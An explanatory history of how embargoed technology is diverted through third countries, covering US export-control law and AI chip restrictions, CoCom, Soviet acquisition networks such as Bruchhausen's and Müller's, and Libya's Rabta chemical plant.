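# Diversion of embargoed technology through third countries, from Soviet computers to AI chips

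## What diversion through a third country is

Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or authorised. It often runs through a third country. A company in a friendly state lawfully buys a machine, which is then sent on to a state that is not allowed to have it. The Soviet Union obtained Western computers this way during the Cold War, and Libya and Iran bought embargoed goods through Hong Kong, Dubai and Malaysia. Today, disputes over diversion are mostly about AI chips, the powerful processors (usually GPUs) that train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022.

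Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning civilian products, such as computers, jet engines or machine tools, that also have military value. Governments seldom want to stop all trade in them, so they allow sales to some countries and forbid them to others. A diverter can then buy the goods through a permitted country and send them on to a forbidden one.

Diversion through third countries was a major channel by the end of the Cold War. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, reviewed the intelligence evidence, some of it highly classified. Its report, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), concluded that by 1990 most successful Soviet acquisitions of Western technology came through diversion or through lawful purchases in third countries. The panel counted the two together, so the share from diversion alone can't be determined from its finding.

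### One server, from maker to real user

In a hypothetical case, an American company makes a server with eight AI chips, and sending it to China requires a licence that the US government would refuse. The maker sells the server to a distributor in a friendly country, who sells it to a local reseller. The reseller has an order from a data-centre company, the declared end user, which has signed a statement that it will install the server in its own building. The company never switches the server on. Instead, a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for other people's goods, collects the crate and sends it on to the real user in China.

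The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern each of these handovers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

The shipment to the distributor is an export, which *Part 734* of BIS's EAR defines as any actual shipment out of the United States. It may be lawful. A licence is a government's permission for a particular shipment or series of shipments, and many goods can go to many countries without one. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The maker has done nothing wrong if it has good reason to believe the story about the data centre and either holds a licence or doesn't need one for the friendly country.

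Goods are in transit when they pass through a country on their way somewhere else. Transshipment means moving them from one ship or aircraft to another at a port along the way. Both happen every day at any large port. Under the EAR, an export that will transit a country counts as an export to the final destination. If the people arranging a sale already know the server will end up in China, they therefore break the law on the first leg, whatever address is on the crate.

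The two sales inside the friendly country cross no border, but they can still count as what BIS calls an in-country transfer, which is a change in the end user or end use of an item within one foreign country. The transfer is itself a breach if the licence tied the server to a named user or if US rules forbid delivery to the new user. Otherwise it is an ordinary domestic sale.

The clearest breach occurs when the goods leave the third country for China. Sending an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another is a re-export. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explained in the 1980s that a re-exporter needs US approval if the same item would have needed a licence to go directly from the United States to the final country. A re-export can take place entirely outside the United States, between companies with no American owners or staff.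 BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for foreign firms, warns that they may need a US licence for goods of American origin or with some other American connection.

The data-centre company in this story is a pass-through buyer, a company that buys as the supposed final user and sends the goods on. If its owners set it up to hide the real customer, it is also a front company. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and it excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. The company named on the form was therefore never the end user. An intermediary is not in itself a warning sign. Shipping papers commonly name an intermediate consignee, an agent such as a bank or forwarder that helps get the goods to the ultimate consignee. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives them.

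The liability of the maker, the distributor and the forwarder depends largely on what they knew. Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Enforcers may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A salesman who learns that the customer's building has far too little electricity for the servers on order, and decides not to ask about it, may have knowledge in the legal sense even if nobody mentioned China to him. Ignorance is not always a defence. In the 1980s the Commerce Department could already impose civil penalties for unintentional violations, as the National Academies noted, while criminal prosecution was generally reserved for wilful ones.

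### Trade that resembles diversion

The National Academies distinguished diversion from illegal sales, in which a manufacturer, an agent or a later buyer knowingly sells a controlled item directly to the forbidden country. The best-known illegal sale is the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine Company of Japan sold the Soviet Union high-precision milling machines, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the numerical controls. The Soviet Union used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track.

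Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the suppliers did not try to use a third country. The Norwegian supplier listed the machine controls on the licence papers as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese supplier listed the machines as older, uncontrolled models. An inspector at the port of departure has some chance of catching a sale like that, or plain smuggling, because the description or the destination is already false. In a diversion, both may be accurate when the goods leave, and the deception is about what happens to them afterwards.

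Lawful trade through a hub is harder to distinguish from diversion. Distributors in places like Singapore supply a whole region, so the hub imports far more than its own residents use, and re-exporting to a permitted customer is legal. US licensing has long allowed such trade. Under the distribution licence of the 1980s, approved foreign distributors could resell controlled goods within agreed territories without separate approval for each sale.

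A large import figure is therefore weak evidence of diversion by itself. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed quickly in the ranking of importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes the rise largely to data centres built to serve customers in China remotely, and probably in part to diversion.

Buying goods that a third country makes itself is not diversion. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, restricted most personal computers until 1990, but even before then Soviet buyers could lawfully buy machines built entirely in Taiwan or South Korea if the machines contained no controlled American components.

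Renting computing power abroad is different again, because the chips stay in the data centre named in the export papers and the customer uses them over a network. Before BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access in November, it advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

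### CoCom

During the Cold War the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. They agreed on its framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1953, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), Norway, Denmark, Canada, West Germany, Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined. Spain and Australia joined later, making seventeen members. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed out to protect their neutrality, although Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally. CoCom ended on 31 March 1994.

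CoCom's members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most of the arguments were over the industrial list, which had three grades of control. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods to communist countries unless CoCom granted an exception. They could sell a second group in limited quantities, and a third freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale.

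CoCom representatives met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale, but members rarely did. The committee turned down 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These figures may overstate how permissive the committee was, because governments often kept awkward cases away from it and settled them privately at a high level.

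CoCom was not based on a treaty, and probably not on any written agreement. Its decisions were not legally binding, and only national courts and agencies could punish a firm that ignored them. A government could declare a national interest and go ahead with a sale that the others had rejected, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years. In the early days the United States could use its aid as leverage. In 1949 its aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid, and after that CoCom held together mainly because its members found it useful.

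The allies never agreed on re-exports. They all supported a system of import certificates and delivery verification, which made the importing country's government responsible for stopping controlled goods from going on to a forbidden destination. The United States also claimed a continuing say over American goods after their sale abroad, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American machine had to apply to Washington for a licence as though it were a US company. Galeev and Sastry write that the United States was the only one of the seventeen members to impose re-export controls. The National Academies found that Canada, France, Japan, Britain and West Germany all objected to the claim, and Canada, France and Britain passed laws to protect their sovereignty against it.

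### The American system today

No body with CoCom's power of veto has taken its place. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser successor, keeps common lists of sensitive goods, but each participating government decides for itself what to license. Governments enforce the controls under their own national laws, and the laws that apply to AI chips are mostly American.

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act authorises controls on exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It also authorises a list of foreign parties that the government considers a threat to national security and foreign policy. BIS can therefore restrict a sale because of what the item is and where it is going, or because of who will receive it.

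The United States still claims control over re-exports, and the claim is now broad. The EAR cover everything inside the United States, including goods merely passing through, and all goods of US origin wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value: 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones, with no minimum for certain items. They even cover some goods made entirely abroad with specified American technology or software, or in plants that depend on it. This last provision matters a great deal for AI chips, because the American firms that design these chips have most of them made in Asia. A company must comply with the EAR even if it has complied with its own country's law.

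The Entity List is the best-known control on recipients. A foreign party on it may receive covered goods only with a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The list works by name, and some companies have got round it by trading through unlisted affiliates, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule that November. The suspension runs until 10 January 2027, so for now an unlisted subsidiary does not automatically share its parent's restrictions.

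These powers apply in places that American officials cannot always inspect in person. BIS may investigate and inspect goods abroad, but its rules require officials to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and in practice an inspector needs the host government's cooperation. CoCom's members had at least agreed on whom to keep technology from, and Galeev and Sastry argue that no such agreement exists today.

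### Why the route runs through friendly countries

A friendly country is useful to a diverter because goods can go there without a licence, or with one that officials grant readily. The goods may then ship without any official checking the buyer's claims. Diverting AI chips this way has become harder in some places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

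A busy port also makes diverted goods harder to spot, because one crate of servers looks like another and most of those leaving may be going to legitimate customers. The National Academies found that during the Cold War some diverted goods went on to the Soviet bloc without ever landing in the country that had supposedly imported them, while others were first built into larger products.

A re-export that violates the EAR may be legal in the country where it takes place. In the 1980s the National Academies named Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea, Switzerland, Sweden and Austria as industrialised economies outside CoCom without comparable export controls, though Austria enforced re-export conditions set by the country of origin. Even where a government had promised to help, enforcement was often weak. The 1991 panel attributed this to agencies without enough money or technical skill, penalties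 too small to matter, governments that did not share the Western view of the Soviet threat, and the profits to be made.

Officials who want to stop diversion have to decide which destination countries should require an export licence, check buyers before the sale, and afterwards inspect the goods or verify their location remotely. They also have to estimate how much is being diverted and punish offenders heavily enough to deter others.

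## How computers and chip-making equipment reached the Soviet Union

Soviet diversions usually began when a factory or design bureau asked for a particular Western machine. Officials in Moscow decided how much to pay for it, and a spy or a trader went to get it. Investigators reconstruct a chain by finding out who requested the machine, which middleman took the order, which company posed as the buyer, what was written on the shipping papers and which countries the crates crossed. Some links usually remain unknown, but the record for the 1970s and early 1980s is more complete than usual because of a Senate inquiry, several prosecutions and a KGB officer who spied for France.

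### Orders and collectors

The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) oversaw Soviet weapons development. It compiled twelve defence industries' requests for Western equipment and documents into a list. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes the system in detail. By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requests a year. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power, to pay for them.

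Soviet ministries requested specific items. In the mid-1970s the radio ministry wanted technical documents on IBM's 370 series of mainframes, dated no earlier than 1974, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips, the Fairchild/Xincom tester, to copy and to use in its factories. That job went to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

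The KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, did most of the collecting. In the late 1970s, they and their East European partners met 60 to 70 per cent of the requests that the VPK counted as fully satisfied. The KGB had about 300 technology officers abroad, in a branch called Line X. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected scientific material as part of their work. Many worked under cover in trade offices, at the airline Aeroflot or in the merchant fleet. The State Committee for Science and Technology tried to buy technology openly and legally, and asked the intelligence services for whatever it couldn't get that way.

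The VPK mostly wanted single specimens to study and copy. A chip factory needs dozens of the same machine, and the Soviet Union bought those through a separate programme under the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Most of the staff in the ministry office that ran it were intelligence officers, and the office grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. In one year in the early 1970s, the programme illegally obtained 30 crystal pullers, which draw out the silicon that chips are cut from; 99 diffusion furnaces, which bake impurities into the silicon; and 10 mask aligners, which position the circuit pattern.

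This programme depended on private traders, whom the Americans called diverters-for-hire. A trader agreed a contract in Moscow, out of reach of Western police, and the Soviet side paid him by letter of credit. He then set up companies, bought the goods, shipped them and sometimes installed them. He might not know whether his customer was a trade official or a spy, and it made little difference to him. The Soviet officials ran almost no legal risk. According to the white paper, the manufacturers rarely knew that their goods were being diverted.

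The system was less orderly than the VPK's list suggests. Drawing on Soviet archives, Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all seek the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines and bid against each other.

### Where the CIA's figures came from

The CIA released its first public estimate in April 1982, and the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints it. The agency said that the Soviet Union had illegally acquired hundreds of pieces of chip-making equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, over about ten years. It said the equipment and know-how together could meet all of the Soviet military's need for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total need.

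The CIA cited a former Soviet intelligence officer and a former East European one on how collection worked, but it did not explain how it got from a count of machines to 100 per cent. The figure is also an estimate of what the equipment could do if combined. Galeev and Sastry describe ministries that outbid each other and hoarded, which makes it doubtful that anyone combined the equipment.

The 1985 white paper gives larger and more detailed numbers: more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment since the early 1970s, and more than 300 firms in over 30 countries taking part in diversions. For 1976 to 1980, it reports more than 30,000 pieces of hardware of all kinds and over 400,000 technical documents. The paper names no author, and the Defense Department registered it as its own, but the CIA probably wrote at least a large part of it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis,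 hinted at this when he sent out a copy, telling the recipient that "you may find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

The VPK figures in the 1985 paper have a better basis than the 1982 estimate. They draw on the VPK's annual accounts of what it had ordered, received and used, and the paper says the United States and its allies obtained the information directly. The paper acknowledges that Soviet managers had reasons to exaggerate the benefits, but still describes the savings estimates as conservative.

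The figure of 2,500 machines covers both controlled and uncontrolled equipment, so it includes lawful purchases and can't be used as a count of diversions. The only citation for the trade programme as a whole is to "numerous sources and data".

About a third of the VPK's requests were at least partly met each year, which the paper treats as a sign that export controls and counterintelligence had some effect. But the number of requests also grew by about 15 per cent a year, which it treats as a sign that collection was succeeding and that the ministries expected more.

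### The Bruchhausen network, 1977–80

Werner Bruchhausen, a West German electronics engineer, incorporated four companies in Southern California on a single day in October 1974, all at the same address in Marina del Rey. He later added eight more. The main one was California Technology Corporation, or CTC. Anatoli Maluta, a Russian-born American, ran it for him with Sabina Dorn Tittel.

The case was one of the main examples in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), the record of five days of hearings. Fred Asselin, an investigator on the subcommittee's staff, reconstructed the network from Commerce, Justice and Customs information. An online dossier, *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, reproduces his summary along with press reports and court papers.

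The orders came through West Germany. Hans-Jürgen Koenig managed ADT, an affiliate in Düsseldorf, for six months in 1977. He told American investigators that one of its departments sold only to the Soviet Union. All those sales went through Elorg, the Soviet state importer of electronics. In 1978 a new company, Techma, took over the Soviet business, and another, Elmasch, served the rest of the Eastern bloc.

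According to Koenig, Bulgaria asked Elmasch in about June 1978 for American equipment to etch chips and bond them into their packages, and placed a formal order in September. The order went through ADT to Maluta in California. Elmasch marked Bulgarian orders with the code 7200, and executives avoided naming Eastern customers on the telephone because they feared someone was listening.

Maluta's side then bought the goods. Bruchhausen's agents assured manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States, according to the federal appeals court ruling *United States of America v. Werner Bruchhausen* (Ninth Circuit, 1992). Manufacturers that believed them had no reason to seek an export license. Between 1977 and 1980, CTC and its sister companies bought more than $10.5 million worth of electronics, most of it subject to export controls.

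The export papers were false. The agents prepared two invoices for each shipment. One showed the true value and went to Bruchhausen in Germany. The other travelled with the goods and showed a tenth of that value. Bruchhausen thought customs officers would be less likely to open a crate with a low declared value. Export declarations described computers and military communications equipment as "electrical" or "meters". The agents did not apply for licences, also on his instructions. Asselin counted more than 300 shipments of controlled goods in the four years, none properly licensed.

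Most of the crates went to associated companies in West Germany, then to Switzerland or Austria, and finally to the Soviet Union or its allies. CTC's German managers believed they were not breaking German law because the goods were only passing through. Koenig doubted this, since West Germany also required export licences for goods in transit.

In June 1981 German and American customs agents found from an Austrian dealer's records that microwave receivers supposedly sold to the Yugoslav defence ministry had gone straight to a trading organisation in Moscow. They also traced four Fairchild/Xincom memory testers, the type the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) wanted, one to a Hungarian company and three to a buyer in East Germany. It is unknown whether any of the four filled the VPK's order.

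The partners had already fallen out by then. In May 1980 Bruchhausen and Koenig turned up unannounced in Los Angeles and searched the files. They concluded that Maluta was overcharging them by 10 to 20 per cent, and Bruchhausen fired him. In April 1981 the Commerce Department announced that it had barred Bruchhausen, Maluta and Tittel from exporting American goods. A grand jury indicted all three in August, and Maluta and Tittel went to prison.

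Bruchhausen remained free until British authorities arrested him in London in May 1985. In June a second American grand jury indicted him, this time for wire fraud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* (1984) had reported that illegal trading was not an extraditable offence, which is probably why prosecutors chose a different charge. A judge found him guilty on 15 counts in February 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Techno Bandit’ Guilty on 15 Counts* (1987) reported, and sentenced him to 15 years.

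The Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction in 1992. It reasoned that the manufacturers had received the full price, and that their interest in where the goods went afterwards was not property under the wire fraud law. The judges didn't question that the smuggling had taken place, and they noted that other laws might cover it.

### The VAX computers, 1983

According to American officials, Richard Müller, also a West German, diverted technology for hire on a larger scale. The 1985 white paper says he had worked for Soviet customers since the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. Both West Germany and the United States wanted him for illegal exports, but by late 1984 he was living in the Soviet bloc. The allegations against him therefore rest on officials' statements rather than a verdict.

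In 1983 the network tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, with related hardware and software. Engineers could use these machines to design chips, among other things. At least two were VAX-11/782s, a model with two processors. Müller's front company in South Africa acquired the equipment from the United States and passed it to another of his front companies, in West Germany. The network planned to send it on through Sweden to the Soviet Union. Customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized part of it in late 1983 and early 1984.

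Accounts differ on how much of the equipment the authorities stopped. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the seizure of several VAX computers and 30 tons of peripheral equipment. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for technology security, told the magazine that the authorities had recovered only seven of fifteen containers and that most of the equipment had got through. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union*, a much later history, says that customs seized 50 tons in Hamburg and another 100 tons ten days later in Helsingborg, Sweden. According to the 1985 white paper, Sweden and West Germany seized "much of it".

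These accounts can be partly reconciled. The two VAX-11/782s were among the goods seized, so they did not reach Moscow. Bryen's figure of seven containers out of fifteen is the only one that compares the seizures with a total. It is compatible with the white paper, since seven of fifteen could fairly be called "much of it". Most likely, customs stopped seven containers after the other eight had gone through.

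However, only Bryen's word supports the claim that the eight containers arrived, and he was arguing for tighter controls at the time. The same article dates Bruchhausen's indictment to 1977, four years too early, so its other details may also be unreliable. The container count also doesn't distinguish containers full of cables from those full of processors. Nobody has established that a complete VAX-11/782 got through, and the tonnages can't be matched at all.

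The CIA's comment on the case may have added to the confusion. It said that "much larger quantities" of computing and electronic equipment had reached the Soviet Union, but it was referring to diversion in general. Bryen also estimated that Moscow had gained at least five years in several areas of computing, which seems hard to support without an inventory of the missing containers.

### Austria, Switzerland and Sweden

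Both chains passed through West Germany, a CoCom member, before reaching a neutral country. In Bruchhausen's case, West Germany was also the first stop, and a shipment there was routine for an American freight forwarder or customs officer. The neutral country, outside CoCom, was useful for the last leg.

Austria played the largest part in this trade. The Insider reports that about a hundred front companies operated there. They bought computers lawfully from IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Siemens and others, sometimes posing as service centres or research institutes registered in Yugoslavia, and diverted them to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. The KGB probably also had one of its largest groups of technology officers in Vienna.

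Front companies could hide among firms that did genuine trade with the Eastern bloc. The Vienna company in Bruchhausen's network did about 80 per cent of its distribution in Eastern Europe, and many of the electronic parts that Eastern customers wanted were easy to buy in Austria or West Germany. Time's *The KGB* named both Austria and Switzerland in its account of dummy companies that re-exported Western equipment. In the Bruchhausen case, goods passed through Switzerland on their way from West Germany to the Soviet Union.

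Less is known about Sweden. The CIA listed it among the countries with many Soviet- and East European-owned firms, but the same list included Britain, France and West Germany. In the VAX case, Sweden was the last stop on the route and one of the two countries that seized the goods, so a neutral government could evidently stop a shipment if it knew about it and chose to act.

Austria tightened its controls under American pressure, and Washington then sought agreements with other neutral states. CoCom's own members were not much more careful about exports to countries outside the group. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) called their surveillance of these exports "the weakest link in the multilateral system". Few members checked foreign buyers or kept a list of known diverters, as the United States did, and they asked only a handful of outside countries for import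 certificates. Some embargoed goods also reached the Soviet Union without passing through a neutral country, as in the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale.

### How the chains came to light

People inside the networks were the best source. Koenig could explain the order codes, the companies' division of labour and what Maluta knew, none of which appeared on a customs form. His account needs some care, because he had run three of the companies and had reason to blame Maluta. The dealer's records and the double invoices broadly supported his account.

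Senator Henry Jackson complained at the 1982 hearings that the Commerce Department would not release export information to investigators until the Secretary had made a special finding in each case. He said the delays had held up counterintelligence and criminal inquiries, particularly the FBI's.

The West learned about the Soviet side of the trade mainly from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whose job gave him access to the files on stolen Western technology. He passed about 4,000 documents and the names of some 200 agents to French counterintelligence. France shared the material, known as the Farewell documents, with President Reagan.

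The 1991 National Academies panel called the papers a unique inside look at how far the Soviet defence ministries got what they asked for. Nothing comparable had become public since. The papers are almost certainly the main source of the VPK figures in the 1985 white paper, though it does not name them as its source. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* links Vetrov's material to the Reagan administration's view that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up, and quotes a line from the white paper.

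The documents listed what the Soviet Union wanted, so the United States could also use them to decide what to offer it. Gus Weiss, an adviser to the US government, proposed supplying Soviet buyers with defective goods. In the best-known story, sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline. A former KGB officer confirmed the explosion but called the sabotage story nonsense and blamed negligence.

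In late 1981, the US Customs Service launched Operation Exodus to catch illegal exports before they left the country. Inspectors at American ports and airports opened outbound cargo and compared it with the papers. This might have worked against CTC, whose crates of computers left California as "electrical" goods. Exporters complained that Exodus delayed lawful shipments, often over mistakes in the paperwork. The operation could also do little about goods that left with accurate papers and were diverted later.

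### What the goods were worth

American officials believed that the equipment had transformed Soviet chip-making. According to the 1985 white paper, the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985, and the equipment accounted for much of the change. William Casey, the CIA director, said that Western technology had equipped the Soviet chip centre at Zelenograd "literally from scratch". The prosecutor at Bruchhausen's trial told reporters outside the courtroom that one diverted plant had raised the share of usable chips from 10 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. This is weaker evidence than testimony would be.

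The estimates of the lead were rough. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in about 1984 that the lead had shrunk from 10–12 years to 3–5, but he dated the longer lead to the mid-1960s, a decade earlier than the white paper does. The people who produced these estimates also wanted stricter controls. The press report *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says* noted that the extent of the damage was in dispute even in 1982.

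From 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies modelled their Ryad mainframes on IBM's 360 and 370 series, which spared them much of the risk of designing a new family of computers. The makers of one Soviet microprocessor copied Intel's 8080A closely, including part of its product number. The VPK, the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, reported that Western technology had saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980.

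But engineers can start copying a machine only after someone has obtained it. They then have to trace the design and work out how to manufacture it, while the original maker moves on to the next one. IBM had announced the 360 series five years before work on Ryad began. Once the Soviet Union had chosen IBM's design, it also needed IBM's software, so the CIA expected the collecting to continue.

The white paper predicted that copying would get harder and that the gap in microelectronics would widen again. Newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections, and engineers would have to trace them all and also master the manufacturing process.

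The 1991 panel was more sceptical of the effort, citing Defense Department and intelligence estimates that Soviet acquisitions had not reduced the West's overall lead. The United States was ahead in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, compared with 13 in 1986, and the Soviet Union was on average at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key areas. Galeev and Sastry put much of the blame on rival Soviet ministries, which competed for the computers after they arrived instead of sending them where they would be most useful.

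These views conflict less than they seem to, because the panel looked at 20 technologies at the end of the 1980s, while the white paper's estimate was for microelectronics in 1985. Diversion probably gave the Soviet Union a working chip industry years earlier than it could have built one alone. The production equipment was probably more useful than the computers, because it could make chips for many different systems. But because the industry relied on copying and imported machines, it had little chance of catching up with the firms it copied.

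### Recurring features of a chain

The two cases have much in common, although the evidence on Bruchhausen is far more complete.

| Feature | Bruchhausen network, 1977–80 | Müller's VAX computers, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Elorg in Moscow, and buyers elsewhere in the Eastern bloc | The Soviet Union; Müller usually dealt with its foreign trade officials |
| Middleman | Private trader with a dozen California companies and affiliates in Europe | Private trader with dozens of companies in several countries |
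| Apparent buyer | California company that promised to keep the goods in the United States | Front company in South Africa |
| Route | United States, West Germany, Switzerland or Austria, Eastern bloc | United States, South Africa, West Germany, Sweden, Soviet Union |
| Concealment | Vague descriptions, invoices at a tenth of the value, no licence applications | Successive front companies with no visible link to Müller |
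| Main evidence | An insider's account, business records and invoices | Goods seized by customs in two countries |
| Amount that got through | Most of more than 300 shipments | Probably eight of fifteen containers, contents unknown |

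## How Libya and Iran bought through Hong Kong, Dubai and Malaysia

Soviet ministries usually wanted a particular machine, which a customs officer could recognise by opening the right crate. Libya wanted a chemical-weapons factory in the 1980s and a uranium enrichment plant around 2000. Nobody would openly sell it either facility, so it bought pipes, drawings, machine tools and aluminium parts from suppliers in many countries. Iranian buyers obtained electronics in a similar way. Most of these goods had ordinary civilian uses, so an official checking a single order might find nothing wrong, even if the papers described the goods accurately.

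### The two Pharma 150 plants

The main supplier of the Libyan chemical plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company based in Lahr. In November 1984 Imhausen signed a contract worth 32.4 million marks with a Hong Kong company, Pen Tsao Materia Medica Center, promising know-how for a plant to make fine chemicals and drug ingredients. Auditors found the contract four years later, and the West German government described it in a report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1989).

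Pen Tsao was Imhausen's front company. Relying on press reports, Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair*, dates its founding to April 1987. That date must be too late if Pen Tsao signed a contract in 1984.

Two projects were called Pharma 150, the factory at Rabta in Libya and one that Imhausen built on an industrial estate in Hong Kong as cover for it. Suppliers who asked where their goods were going could therefore be given a real address. Teves, which sold cooling equipment, said that Hong Kong was the final destination. Salzgitter Industriebau, a state-owned engineering company, said it had supplied pipes and electrical equipment for a pharmaceutical plant. It at first denied drawing up the plans for Rabta, but it later emerged that it had met Imhausen several times to discuss the work in Libya.

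Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi-born businessman, did much of the other buying through his company IBI. He told Imhausen what Rabta needed and placed large orders with German building firms, whose representatives thought they were supplying a metal works. Toshiba provided a power station, believing it was for a desalination plant.

The shipping papers for Rabta were less accurate than the orders. In February 1986 the ship *Wilhelm Schulte* left Hamburg with Hong Kong as its stated destination, took on chemicals in Antwerp and reportedly delivered its cargo to Tripoli. The owner of an Antwerp trading company allegedly falsified the freight documents at Barbouti's request. Belgian police arrested the owner in January 1989 for fraud and forgery. According to Zanders, Belgian law did not allow him to be prosecuted for the shipments themselves.

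### What West German officials knew

The BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, reported as early as April 1980 that Libya might be developing a chemical-weapons plant. Its later reports often gave the wrong location. In 1983 it placed a working mustard-gas factory near Abu Kammash, on the coast, and withdrew that claim only in October 1988. In 1986 it suggested a nuclear research centre at Tajura as the location.

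The best early lead came on 5 July 1985, when the West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project, with a German state-owned company taking part. Specialists on the project had become suspicious because the customer was hiding the location and wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones. The source mentioned Libya as the real destination. Senator Jesse Helms put an English digest of the government's report into the Senate record, where it was printed with *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms, 1989). The digest misdates the tip to 1984.

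The licensing office checked its files within days and found that Imhausen had not applied for any export licences, for Hong Kong or anywhere else. The BND replied that glass pipes were no sign of poison gas and that many German companies could build such a plant. Imhausen does not appear in the government's chronology again until May 1988.

The lack of applications proved little, because much of what Imhausen sold needed no licence. Since August 1984 West Germany had controlled chemical plant equipment suitable for making poison gas, and at the time it was the only country to do so. But the law didn't cover know-how or the plant's electronic process controller, a general-purpose civilian device. The Bundesregierung's *Zum Problem einer Proliferation von chemischen Massenvernichtungsmitteln durch Firmen aus der Bundesrepublik* (1990) explains that the manufacturer had asked for a certificate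 confirming that the controller wasn't covered, and received one valid for every country without having to name a destination. The controller would have needed a licence only if someone had specially programmed it to run controlled equipment, which an export clerk could not have seen from the outside.

Other agencies each had some information about IBI but did not put it together. In October 1986 a foreign service asked West Germany's domestic intelligence agency about IBI's Frankfurt office, mentioning a microbiological research centre in Libya. The agency saw no link to terrorism, kept no record and told nobody. In March 1988 customs investigators received a tip about IBI and closed the file within days.

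Foreign intelligence and satellite images revived the case. In June 1987 a partner service told the BND that a nerve-gas factory near Rabta was almost finished, and in August the BND confirmed the site from images from the French SPOT satellite. In July 1988 a friendly service mentioned IBI, Pen Tsao and Imhausen together. Chancellor Helmut Kohl first heard of Imhausen's possible role that October, and in November the director of the CIA briefed him in Washington.

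Even then, investigators could not find an offence. In December 1988 an informant led them to boxes of IBI's papers. These contained specifications for Pharma 150 and correspondence with Imhausen, but no evidence of an export that needed a licence. More boxes, found in January, contained a telex about shipping an ingredient of mustard gas from Hong Kong to Libya. Auditors who examined Imhausen's books that month concluded that it had lawfully sold know-how to Hong Kong and found no sign that the know-how had gone on to Libya.

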